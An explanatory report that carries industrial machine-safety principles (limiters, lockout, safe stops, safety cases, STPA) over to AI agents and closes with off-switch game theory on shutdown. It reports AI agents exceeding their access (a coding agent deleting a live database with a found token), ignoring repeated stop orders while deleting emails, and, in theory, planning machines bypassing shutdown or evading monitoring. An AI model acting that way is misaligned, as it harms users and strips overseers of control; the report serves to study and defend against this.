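A safety filter, another form of runtime assurance, changes the proposed command just enough to make it safe instead of handing over to a second controller. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, describe the drawbacks of both approaches. Filters must solve an optimisation problem while the machine runs and can cause chattering, or rapid switching back and forth. Simplex, which hands over control, limits the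 complex controller to the region from which engineers can certify that the safe controller will recover. Their design for a mobile robot enlarges that region by switching between several safe controllers. It kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when a network trained to imitate demonstrations was steering.

Engineers normally prove in advance that the safe controller works. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace this proof. In one of its case studies, neural networks controlled groups of simulated F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. Safety then depends on the check correctly predicting where each command will lead.

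*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes the principle as separating capability from authority. Developers can make the learned controller as capable as possible, but its commands reach the motors only while the monitor's conditions are met.

### A speed limiter for a learned arm

Suppose a learned policy (a network that turns sensor readings into commands) moves the arm that loads the press, and there is no fence. A safety-rated limiter calculates the highest safe speed from the distance to the nearest person, using the formula for speed and separation monitoring. With the same values as before (a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds, braking at 3.33 metres per second squared and margins of 0.2 metres), it would treat a proposed speed of 1.2 metres per second like this:

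| Distance to the person | Highest safe speed | Speed of the arm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 1.43 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| 0.8 m | 0.65 m/s | 0.65 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0.23 m/s | 0.23 m/s |
| 0.3 m | 0 | 0 |

The limits would stay the same if the policy malfunctioned and proposed 12 metres per second, or if developers retrained it. The engineer therefore has to show a performance level only for the scanner, the limiter and the circuit that cuts power if the arm exceeds its limit.

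The limiter protects people only if its inputs are right. It needs the distance from a sensor that the policy cannot influence, the arm's measured speed instead of the commanded one, an upper bound on how fast people move, and a lower bound on how hard the arm can brake. Suppose the policy picks up a heavy die that halves the arm's braking. At a distance of 0.8 metres, the limiter would still allow 0.65 metres per second, a speed that now requires 1.18 metres of separation. The correct limit would be 0.38 metres per second. The designer can prevent this by always assuming the heaviest load or by measuring the load with a safety-rated sensor.

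A limiter also protects only against hazards it can measure. A speed limit doesn't stop a policy from picking up a knife or dropping a hot part on somebody's foot. Each of these hazards needs its own safeguard, so the designer has to anticipate it. This is harder with a learned policy, which may use the gripper in ways nobody planned.

### What standards say about AI in a safety function

The main international document is TR 5469, a technical report that ISO/IEC (2024) published in January. It describes three cases: AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. The person-detecting network in the soldering trial by Kim and colleagues is an example of the first case, and the speed limiter is an example of the second.

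A technical report informs engineers but sets no requirements, so ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are turning the report into a technical specification, TS 22440. They registered part 1, on requirements, in May 2024. Part 2 will contain guidance and part 3 examples. The comment period on the committee draft of part 3 closed in April 2026. In October, *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) still described the specification as under development.

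That paper also shows how engineers apply the existing guidance. They first assign the AI system to one of six usage levels. At level A1, the AI makes automated decisions within a safety function. At level D, it has no effect on the safety function, because the designers have sufficiently separated the two. The engineers then assign the AI technology to a class, based on how far existing safety standards can be applied to it.

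The system in the paper predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread through a confined space, which helps operators understand the danger. Its designers put it at level D because a separate emergency shutdown with conventional logic provides the protection. A wrong prediction might lead to an unnecessary shutdown but would not disable the protection. Level D even allows a model that keeps learning during operation. The level therefore depends mostly on the architecture, and designers can avoid the hardest questions by keeping the AI out of the safety function.

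### The EU Machinery Regulation

Requirements with legal force come from the EU's new Machinery Regulation, European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which applies from 20 January 2027. Some of them are specific to machines with "self-evolving behaviour":

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that the manufacturer can foresee from the way the machine is meant to evolve.
- The control system must not make the machine act outside its defined task and movement space.
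- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
- Software that performs a safety function must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.

Two further rules apply to every machine but matter most for those that learn. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. Once someone gives a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping. A robot arm with a learned control policy and a separate limiter fits these rules well, because the policy can change while the limits stay fixed.

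The regulation requires an independent body to assess any safety component with self-evolving behaviour that uses machine learning to perform a safety function. By contrast, the maker of an ordinary light curtain may assess its own product if it follows the listed standards. If the learned safety system is built into a machine, the independent body assesses only that system. This rule does not require outside assessment for the learned policy behind the limiter, but it may require it for a learned camera that detects people.

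The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers the many networks that learn only during development and stay fixed once the machine is sold. Cristal Standards (2025), a commercial blog, argues that it does, because the unpredictable behaviour comes from the training. The plain meaning of "evolving" suggests otherwise. The broad reading better fits the purpose of outside assessment, since one reason for requiring it is uncertainty in the methods of risk assessment, and a fixed network is no more fully specified than one that keeps learning. But a blog post is weak support for a legal reading, and a manufacturer would do well to ask an assessment body early.

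The regulation also requires protection against corruption. Connecting another device to the machine must not create a hazard. The manufacturer must identify the software and data that safety depends on and protect them against accidental or intentional changes, and the machine must collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not. Another clause requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by third parties. The regulation goes further here than ISO 12100, which mostly leaves deliberate attacks out of the risk assessment.

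Manufacturers have complained that they cannot prepare for the cybersecurity requirements in time. In January, CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) asked the European Commission to postpone them, because the relevant standards were not due until late 2026. The amendments the EU adopted in July did not postpone the requirements.

### How it fits with the AI Act

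Under the original version of the EU's AI Act of 2024, a manufacturer of a learned safety component for machinery would have had to meet the act's requirements for high-risk AI systems as well as those of the product law. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which grew out of changes the Commission proposed in 2025, moved machinery to a different list, to which most of the AI Act does not apply directly. According to EUROGIP, manufacturers in principle no longer need a separate assessment under the AI Act.

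The substance of the AI Act's requirements is meant to return through the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add health and safety requirements for high-risk AI to that regulation, reflecting the Act's rules on matters such as risk management, human oversight and the reporting of serious incidents. These must apply by 2 August 2028. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by KAN, the German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation, notes that the change came at short notice and long remained contentious. From January 2027 until the new requirements apply, a learned safety component will have to meet the Machinery Regulation's own clauses but not the AI Act's more detailed ones.

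The Omnibus also narrows what counts as a safety function under the AI Act. An AI system performs a safety function only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property. A system that only improves performance or convenience does not qualify. The learned policy that moves the arm would therefore not be a safety component, even though it causes the movements that the limiter has to restrain. Excluding the policy is reasonable as long as the limiter works and covers every serious hazard.

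### Robots that fall when they stop

All these arrangements need a safe state that the machine can reach reliably. The arm's brakes provide one without electricity or computation. A humanoid robot has to keep computing and moving its joints to stay upright, so a category 0 stop, which removes the power, can make it fall on someone. The Siemens study *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the fail-passive gap.

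In a test cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, a Unitree G1, a commercially available humanoid, carried small cubes along a conveyor. A light curtain guarded the open side. When something broke the beams, a safety controller sent a wireless stop command, and the robot's own balancing software stopped it while keeping it upright. Established methods cover the system up to the point where the safety controller sends the command. In a conventional installation, two monitored contactors would then cut the power, with about 1.45 dangerous failures per billion hours in Siemens's reference example. In the humanoid, software on an ordinary computer replaces the contactors, and nobody has a failure rate for it.

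The robot also takes a long time to stop. The electronics normally respond in about a tenth of a second, but the robot then needs 0.3 to 1 second to come to rest. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot has to finish the step first, and braking too hard can make it fall. Ding and colleagues put the worst case at about 1.1 seconds, but their largest values, including up to 192 milliseconds to detect a lost wireless connection, add up to 1.27 seconds. In 1.27 seconds, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers about 2 metres, which is more than the short side of the cell, and the robot may be walking towards them.

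Ding and colleagues interrupted the communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a stable stand every time. This is encouraging, but twelve successes are too few to conclude much from. A robot that fell in one out of five such stops would still get through twelve without falling about 7 percent of the time.

The humanoid lacks the simple safe controller that the Simplex architecture relies on. Researchers have therefore tried to predict when a stop will succeed. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) simulate an emergency stop from many moments in a task and record whether the robot ends up standing. They train a network on the results, concentrating on the borderline cases. The network then monitors the robot and triggers a stop before the robot reaches a position where it can no longer stop safely.

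*Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (Long, Abbeel and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding, at the moment of the stop command, whether a robot should try to stay upright. One network estimates the probability that the robot will succeed in staying upright. A second estimates how close it is to falling, based on its height, tilt and speed. If both estimates have been favourable over the last few readings, the robot tries to stop on its feet. Otherwise it enters a damped mode, in which its joints resist movement as it falls.

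In simulation, the robot stopped upright in 96.4 percent of 179,650 starts from recorded human movements. Of the stops that the two networks approved, 99.78 percent succeeded, so roughly one in 450 ended in a fall. If a light curtain triggered a stop twice per eight-hour shift, the robot would fall about 550 times per million hours, several hundred times the limit for level d. Not every fall injures somebody, and many of the recorded movements were more demanding than factory work, but this estimate excludes deliberate falls. If both percentages refer to the same starts, the networks also rejected about a third of the situations in which the robot could have stopped upright.

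The failures were concentrated in difficult movements. In a separate simulated test with 59 movement sequences, the stop failed in 9 of 510 trials with the easier sequences and in all 30 with the hardest. This supports a simpler measure Ding and colleagues also suggest, restricting the robot's walking speed so that it stays in positions from which it can recover. They doubt that a learned monitor alone can provide the evidence needed for certification, and it has the same specification and failure-rate problems as any other learned component.

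### The state of the humanoid standard

Existing standards leave out robots that balance themselves. ISO explained in its proposal for a new standard that the one for driverless trucks excludes balancing machines, and that ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around. The new standard, ISO 25785-1, is for industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning they need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It covers legged robots and balancing robots on wheels, but only in workplaces where public access is barred or restricted. A second part will cover complete installations.

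By mid-2026, part 1 had become a committee draft, which experts review before a wider vote. DIN's *prEN ISO 25785-1* shows that work on a European version began in January. In September, Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026) cited a guide's finding that none of five ISO documents on humanoid and legged robots had been published. A Chinese draft guideline proposes at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

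Manufacturers who want to sell a humanoid in Europe in January 2027 will therefore probably have to argue from the Machinery Regulation's general requirements, without a dedicated standard to follow. The easiest case to make is for a robot behind a fence strong enough to withstand its fall, because the fence protects people even if the robot falls over.

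## Which principles carry over to limiting an AI system?

The argument for putting a humanoid robot behind a fence also applies to an AI agent. An agent is a language model that operates software tools such as email, a database or a payment system, often without a person approving each step. Nobody has a reliable failure rate for the model, but its owner can limit what the tools allow it to do.

Seven principles of machine safety have close counterparts for an AI agent that only makes mistakes. An agent that planned might have reasons to avoid being stopped and could look for weak points in its safeguards, so this comparison does not cover it.

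### Remove the access before guarding it

In April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a platform for rental businesses, in nine seconds. According to PC Gamer's *Here we go again AI deletes entire company database and all backups*, the agent was doing a routine task in a test environment when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider, using an access token it had found. The token was meant for something else but had "blanket authority" at Railway. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that a single call could wipe a volume without confirmation, and that the backups were on the same volume. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026).

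A confirmation step would have been a safeguard, and separate backups would have removed a common-cause failure. The first-step measure would have been a token that could not delete volumes, so that the same bad decision produced only an error message.

Software engineers call this principle least privilege. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, apply it to agents that operate X-ray instruments at Argonne National Laboratory. They recommend placing a gateway between the agent and the instruments that exposes only a short list of channels. The agent can read these channels but can change them only if its task requires it. Changing the agent's code cannot lift this restriction. They also prefer to give the agent one tool that takes an image at a chosen spot, rather than separate control of the motors, shutters and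 detector.

Narrow permissions, like fixed guards, get in the way of some legitimate work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends adjusting permissions to the current task instead of setting them once.

### Isolate the agent instead of telling it to stop

In February 2026, Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta, asked an agent built on the open-source software OpenClaw to suggest which emails to delete, and to do nothing until told. The agent began deleting emails anyway. A screenshot reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2026) shows Yue typing "Do not do that" at 6:01 PM and ordering it to stop twice more over the next two minutes, while the agent kept issuing commands. Yue had to run to the computer hosting the agent to terminate it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident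 1542* (2026).

A typed order has the same weakness as a stop button during repairs, because it works only if everything between the order and the action works. With an AI system, that includes the model's response to the message. The KillBench test in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025) starts from the industrial idea that the ability to halt a process should lie outside the process. For an agent, this means shutting down its computer or revoking its credentials. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that blocks an agent's credentials, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). An operator can use it to halt one request, one agent or a whole company account.

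Credentials can also outlast a shutdown, much as compressed air stays in a clamp after a mechanic closes the valve. Okta, which sells software for managing access, tells administrators to disable the agent's record, the linked application and the authorization server. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but its existing ones work until they expire or somebody revokes them. If they lasted an hour, an agent as fast as the one at PocketOS would have plenty of time to do damage. The administrator should therefore try one of the old tokens and check that the service refuses it, as a mechanic presses the start button after locking out a machine.

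An agent may also have started other agents. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes that revoking one credential should cancel every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. A copy outside this chain of credentials would keep running, but participating services would refuse its requests.

Revocation relies on software, so it resembles OSHA's control-circuit devices more than a disconnect switch. Switching off the computer is closer to physical isolation, but it does not recall a payment the bank has already received or disable a credential another copy of the agent holds. An operator who wants to be sure should do both.

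### Let the exposed person hold the key

In lockout, a machine stays off until each mechanic has removed their own lock. Suppose two engineers are repairing a database that an agent normally updates. Each could place a hold on the agent's write access. The agent would regain access only after both had lifted their holds, even if their manager thought the work was finished.

Du and colleagues recommend a similar lock for instruments that agents, people and automatic scripts share. The lock records its owner, and the instrument rejects or queues everyone else's commands. They want the lock to expire safely if its holder fails. That makes sense for a program that has crashed, but a timer could let the agent back in while a person is still working. A lock held by a person should end only when that person removes it or, if they cannot be reached, through a careful procedure.

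The people at risk are often not the ones operating the agent. The PocketOS outage, for example, also disrupted the company's customers. A company can't give every customer a padlock, but it could at least give the key to someone responsible for them, instead of the team whose deadline depends on the agent.

Requiring human approval does not help if people approve requests without checking them. Casper and colleagues report that the AI companies Anthropic and Perplexity both identify this weakness, called approval fatigue, which develops as users get used to confirmation requests. It resembles the problem of the factory door that an operator has to open 40 times a shift. A similar remedy applies, which is to request approval less often and only for actions that could do real damage.

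### Keep the limits outside the model

Yue's inbox was so large that the agent had to condense its record of the conversation, and it lost the instruction to wait for approval in the process. The safeguard was a sentence in the task controller's memory, so an ordinary memory limit was enough to remove it.

Du and colleagues advise treating an agent as "a fallible operator rather than as a safety controller". They want the instrument's firmware or control software to enforce limits on movement, speed and exposure, so that the limits apply regardless of what the model does. One of their tools sends an agent's commands to a server that carries out one operation at a time. During a scan, the agent can still read a motor's position, but the server rejects any command to move the motor because the scan occupies the only slot.

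The server has two acknowledged gaps. It cannot detect commands that reach the motor by another route, such as a technician's manual adjustment. It also does not request approval, so an agent program without its own approval step would move the hardware without review.

Asking the model whether an action is safe does not replace a separate check. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) describes tests in a simulated workspace where a model either judges a proposed action or chooses the next one. The researchers conclude that the model's safety judgements do not control what it does.

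### Assess the application and not the model

A weak robot arm becomes dangerous when someone puts a knife in its gripper, and a language model can become dangerous too when someone connects it to email. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) describes a calendar agent with tools to list events, change them and send emails. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a work meeting. The agent reschedules the meeting and tells a colleague why. Every tool works correctly and there is no attacker, but together the tools expose private medical information.

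Doshi and colleagues derive rules for this agent. It may not email private details of an event to anyone who is not attending, and it must email every attendee whenever an event changes. A program outside the agent would check each tool call and block it, allow it or ask the user. They tested the rules in a formal model, using software that searches every sequence of steps up to a set length. The software quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. They have not yet built the checking program, which will depend on correct labels for what is private.

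*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which giving language models usable tools changed their safety, even though the prompts and policies stayed the same. The experiment covered only one simulated domain, so the size of the effect may differ in others. But the result supports reassessing an agent whenever it gets a new tool, even if the model has already passed its safety tests.

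### Require a deliberate reset

In the reflector and forklift accidents, the machine resumed work as soon as somebody corrected the fault that had kept it still. At PocketOS, a credential mismatch interrupted the agent's task, and the agent removed the obstacle itself. In a safer design, the agent would treat a refused credential as a stop, report the error, and wait for a person to decide whether it should have access.

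Designers can easily build in an automatic reset by accident. When a faulty payment agent reaches its daily limit, for example, the limit resets at midnight and the agent carries on with the same fault. With a deliberate reset, an employee would find the cause and restore the agent's access, then start it with a separate command.

Changing the model should also require a reset. Casper and colleagues want companies that use agents to recertify an agent's credentials when its underlying model changes. The checksum of a robot's safety settings serves a similar purpose.

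### The safety distance as a time budget

A light curtain has to be far enough from a press for the press to stop before a hand arrives. The owner of an agent can do the same calculation with money instead of distance. The following numbers are an illustration, not data from a real system. An agent makes 20 payments a second of at most $50 each. If something goes wrong, an alarm takes 30 seconds to go off, and a person then needs 5 minutes to halt the agent. The most it can pay out in that time is:

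exposure = payments per second × largest payment × (alarm time + halting time)

This comes to 20 × $50 × 330 = $330,000. Limiting the agent to one payment a second cuts the exposure to $16,500. Letting the alarm suspend payments by itself helps too:

| Payments per second | A person halts the agent (330 s) | The alarm halts it (30 s) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | $330,000 | $30,000 |
| 1 | $16,500 | $1,500 |

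The person takes 300 of the 330 seconds, so an alarm that took 10 seconds instead of 30 would reduce the exposure by only 6 percent. An automatic halt reduces it far more, but it will sometimes stop legitimate payments.

The calculation is in one respect more dependable for AI agents than for machines. Standards writers can only estimate how fast people's hands move, but an agent's owner can set its speed, as long as the payment system enforces the limit.

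Slowing the agent can also delay the alarm. If the alarm needs 600 payments to detect a pattern, it takes 30 seconds at the higher rate but 10 minutes at the lower one. The exposure at one payment a second is then $45,000 instead of $16,500. A $5,000 cap on the total avoids this problem because it limits what the agent can pay out however long people take to respond, just as a mechanical stop limits a robot's reach.

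Some agents act too fast for a human to respond. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* reports an alleged case in which a coding agent deleted about 466 files a second. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal coding agents takes 30 minutes to review a session. At the alleged speed, an agent could delete about 840,000 files in that time. To prevent permanent loss, the owner would have to withhold access, slow the agent down or make deletions reversible.

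### Differences that remain without planning

**AI control has no agreed injury threshold.** A robot may press on a trapped hand with up to 140 newtons. The robot limits are disputed, but they give an integrator something to measure against. The $5,000 cap is one company's choice, and a leaked diagnosis has no obvious unit of harm. Researchers also disagree about what counts as the most serious harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that one influential framework counts only harm on the scale of billions of dollars or thousands of deaths, while another includes helping somebody make a weapon. It also notes that AI developers lack the established standards from which other industries derive safety requirements.

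**An AI agent's reach has no physical limit.** An engineer can work out how far a robot arm can reach and put a fence beyond that point. An agent can reach whatever its credentials open, including any further credentials it finds there. At PocketOS, an agent working on a task in a test environment reached the live database this way. An agent can also affect people who act on its emails. A gateway can limit an agent's reach only if the owner has found every route around it. Casper and colleagues cite Anthropic's argument that file and network restrictions have to be used together, because a compromised agent could use unrestricted file access to escape network restrictions, or the reverse.

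**There are no failure-rate data.** *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, from the security company Cyera, counts 188 cases in which agents did damage without an attacker. Calculating a failure rate also requires the total hours that agents had been running. Over a million hours, 188 cases would be too many even for performance level a, while over 10 billion hours the rate would be within level e. Unreported cases would raise either rate, and a model upgrade can suddenly change an agent's behaviour. The limiter around the agent is easier to test because it is simpler and changes less often.

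**A stop can leave work half done.** Most factory machines are safe at a standstill, but if somebody halts the calendar agent after it moves a meeting but before it tells anyone, people will turn up at the wrong time. A designer can borrow the category 1 stop, in which a robot brakes under control before it loses power. The agent would finish or reverse its current transaction, and an outside system would cut it off if it took too long. Casper and colleagues report that Google Cloud recommends "undo stacks", which group an agent's actions so that somebody can reverse them together. This works for edited files, but not for an email that somebody has read.

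### Safety cases

Someone still has to judge whether an agent's limits are good enough. British industry usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, and several AI companies have since included them in their safety policies.

Feakins and colleagues at the University of York argue that AI safety cases have left out much of the industrial method. Most concentrate on the decision to release a finished model, which developers argue is safe because tests have not found a serious problem. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its hazards throughout its development, and test flights are only part of the evidence. The researchers want developers to start the safety case early, try to eliminate each hazard before reducing it,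 and keep the case up to date until they retire the system.

Eliminating a hazard is often impossible in a general-purpose model. For example, a model's dangerous knowledge about weapons comes from its training data, which are too large to clean completely. This limits the analogy with inherently safe design. Withholding delete permission from one agent is much easier than withholding a skill from a model that thousands of companies will use in different ways.

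AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objects to safety cases because of how they affect people's thinking. According to Feakins and colleagues, he believes developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a good safety case does collect evidence throughout development, and that safety engineers have long warned against "paper safety", in which the document merely confirms a decision already made. The objection still applies when a company writes the case for its own product and wants to release it. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) sensibly suggests that outside auditors review the raw test results as well as the company's argument.

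Commentators disagree about how far the comparison with dangerous industries should go. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes one group that believes the control structures of safety-critical industries need only minor adjustment for advanced AI, and notes that others disagree about how closely the law should follow such analogies. Feakins and colleagues take a middle position. They expect many quantitative methods to work poorly for AI, but consider hazard analysis and documenting remaining risks directly useful.

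### Looking for hazards when nothing has broken

A safety case can be only as good as its list of hazards. The traditional way to make one is failure mode and effects analysis, which goes through the parts of a system and asks how each could fail. At PocketOS, the token, the delete command and the storage volume all worked as designed. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which the engineer Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, looks for this kind of accident by examining how the parts control one another. For the payment agent, it might go like this:

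1. **Losses.** The company names what it cannot accept, such as paying large sums to the wrong people.
2. **Hazards.** It identifies conditions that could lead to the loss, such as payments going out faster than anyone can check them.
3. **Control structure.** It draws a diagram of who can give commands to whom and what feedback they get. An accountant can halt the agent, and the alarm informs the accountant.
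4. **Unsafe control actions.** It asks how each command could cause harm by being absent, present, mistimed or ended wrongly. The accountant might never halt the agent, halt it halfway through a transfer, halt it too late or let it resume too soon.
5. **Causes and constraints.** It looks for reasons and turns them into requirements. If nobody reads the alarm at night, payments must stop automatically unless somebody responds.

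In *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology draws lessons for AI from Leveson's work, including that reliable components are not enough for safety, that probabilities do not guarantee it, and that operators' errors are a product of their environment. The last point fits the German findings on why workers defeat safeguards. Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report from the same perspective. *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022), by Rismani and colleagues, examines the use of STPA and the older failure analysis for machine learning. Their *Beyond the ML Model* (2023) applies both methods to the development of image generators to look for social and ethical risks.

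More recent work concentrates on advanced models. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA can identify causes of hazards that a less structured analysis may miss. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to an AI tool that performs hazard analysis. One of the hazards is a report being emailed with unresolved errors. The researchers turned their results into 29 principles, each tied to the specific code that enforces it.

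Carlucci and colleagues did the most detailed of these studies. They analysed an imaginary AI company, reconstructed from public documents, that uses a coding agent on its own software. Using STPA, they found that a command to kill the agent could come too late even if everybody did their job, because the warning might be waiting in a queue or approval might be slow. They also checked whether the published safety policies assign every task to somebody, and found that the policies name a person who may expand the use of a model before a full audit, but nobody with the matching authority to cut it back.

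A third method was to look for ways that ordinary work could weaken good safeguards. Over several months, a company might grant exceptions to permissions, remove alarms that have never caught a problem, and give reviewers more and more code to check. Each change may be reasonable, but they all weaken the safeguards, much like a common-cause failure. A reviewer who reads the agent's explanation before its code may also check the explanation instead of the code.

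These hazards are possible rather than observed. Carlucci and colleagues had no operating data from inside a company, so they did not rank the hazards by likelihood or severity, and they acknowledge that other analysts might list different ones. They also warn that the third method assumes people and systems are doing their best under imperfect conditions. An agent that deliberately changed its behaviour to evade monitoring would violate that assumption.

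## Would a machine that plans let itself be stopped?

A press works the same way whether or not somebody is about to push its stop button, because its controls don't predict the stop or assign it a value. A machine that plans compares the likely results of its actions, and a stop changes those results. If an agent's goal is to pay 200 invoices, a plan in which somebody halts it after 50 scores worse than one in which nobody does. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point with the line "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". An agent can therefore favor plans that avoid a stop even if no programmer gave it a survival instinct.

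This argument has a gap, because a machine may have several goals, and one of them may be to respect people's wishes (Thorstad 2026, *Revisiting the shutdown problem*). Staying switched on can serve one goal and still be the wrong choice overall. Theorists have therefore tried to work out the conditions under which a planning machine would leave its stop button alone.

### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model the problem as a game between a person and a machine. The machine is considering an action. Its aim is to benefit the person, but only the person can tell whether the action would do so. The machine moves first and can:

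- act at once, bypassing the off switch;
- propose the action and wait, so that the person can allow it or switch the machine off;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

Suppose the action is paying an unusual invoice. With probability 0.6 the invoice is genuine and paying it is worth +10. Otherwise it is fraudulent and paying it is worth −10. If the person always judges correctly, the values are:

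acting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

waiting = 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

The machine does better by waiting, because the person blocks the bad payments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the person is perfectly rational, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the machine is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

People also make mistakes. If the person errs at rate *e*, blocking some genuine invoices and allowing some fraudulent ones, then:

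waiting = 0.6 × (1 − *e*) × 10 + 0.4 × *e* × (−10) = 6 − 10*e*

This is more than 2 only while *e* is below 0.4. At 0.5 the person might as well toss a coin, and waiting is worth 1. The result also depends on how confident the machine is:

| Probability that the action is good | Acting | Waiting, if the person never errs | Error rate above which acting is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 40% |
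| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 5% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0% |

In this example, the machine waits only if the person would be wrong less often than the machine would be if it went ahead. A machine that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, and does worse if the person makes a mistake.

A machine should not always defer to people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn designers against making a machine as uncertain as possible, because it would then be of little use. The more actions the machine has to choose from, the more usefulness it loses.

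The game covers a single decision and has no penalty for waiting. In the third row of the table, waiting gains only half a point, so acting would be better if the delay lost more than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that the person is the machine's only source of information in the game. If the machine could investigate the invoice itself and be wrong less often than the person, it might do better to disable the switch, investigate and then decide. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on the machine's other sources of information as well as on how accurate its confidence is. An agent with access to email and the company's records has many such sources.

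### When the machine's values are wrong

Suppose the machine puts the chance that the invoice is genuine at 0.99 when it is really 0.6, and the person errs 5 percent of the time. The machine calculates that acting is worth 9.8 and waiting 9.4, so it acts. The true values are 2 and 5.5, so the machine's overconfidence leads it to bypass the switch when the person most needs it.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, turns this into a general objection. In the example, a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth either 2 or −50, depending on what the person values. The two cases are equally likely. One machine in ten has a plus sign in its code where there should be a minus, so it calculates +54 instead of −50. Even if the faulty machine learns from the person which case applies, it takes the risky action whatever the person orders, because both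 2 and 54 are more than 1. The disaster happens in 5 percent of games and lowers the average score by 2.5 points, while the other 95 percent can raise it by at most 1.9.

Giving the person a shutdown command changes nothing if the machine decides whether to obey it. If the programmers hard-code obedience, the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. The person then gains 1 point with a sound machine and 0 with a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. But if the machine can avoid the situations in which the command works, the faulty machine will avoid them, and the person again loses on average.

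Hadfield-Menell and colleagues answer that designers must represent the machine's uncertainty accurately. Carey considers this unrealistic, because the machine would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and people mainly need an off switch when the designers have made a mistake. Carey prefers a shutdown that works as long as one small, verified module is correct. Machine builders keep the safety controller separate from the task controller for much the same reason. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) adds that the off-switch result assumes the machine already tries to do what a person values, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

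### When the machine and the person know different things

The original game also assumes that the person has all the relevant information. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a person wants to delete some files and has version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. The machine has obtained code for the job, which is either legacy code, written for version 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. Only the person knows the version, and only the machine knows the type of code. All four combinations are equally likely, and running the code is worth:

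| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the machine always waits, the person does best to refuse on version 1.0, where agreeing averages −1 points, and agree on version 2.0, where it averages +2. The average score is then (−1 + 5) / 4 = 1 point. Both do best if the machine runs legacy code without asking and waits only with modern code, which raises the average to (3 − 1 + 5) / 4 = 1.75. A machine that shares the person's interests exactly will therefore sometimes act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational.

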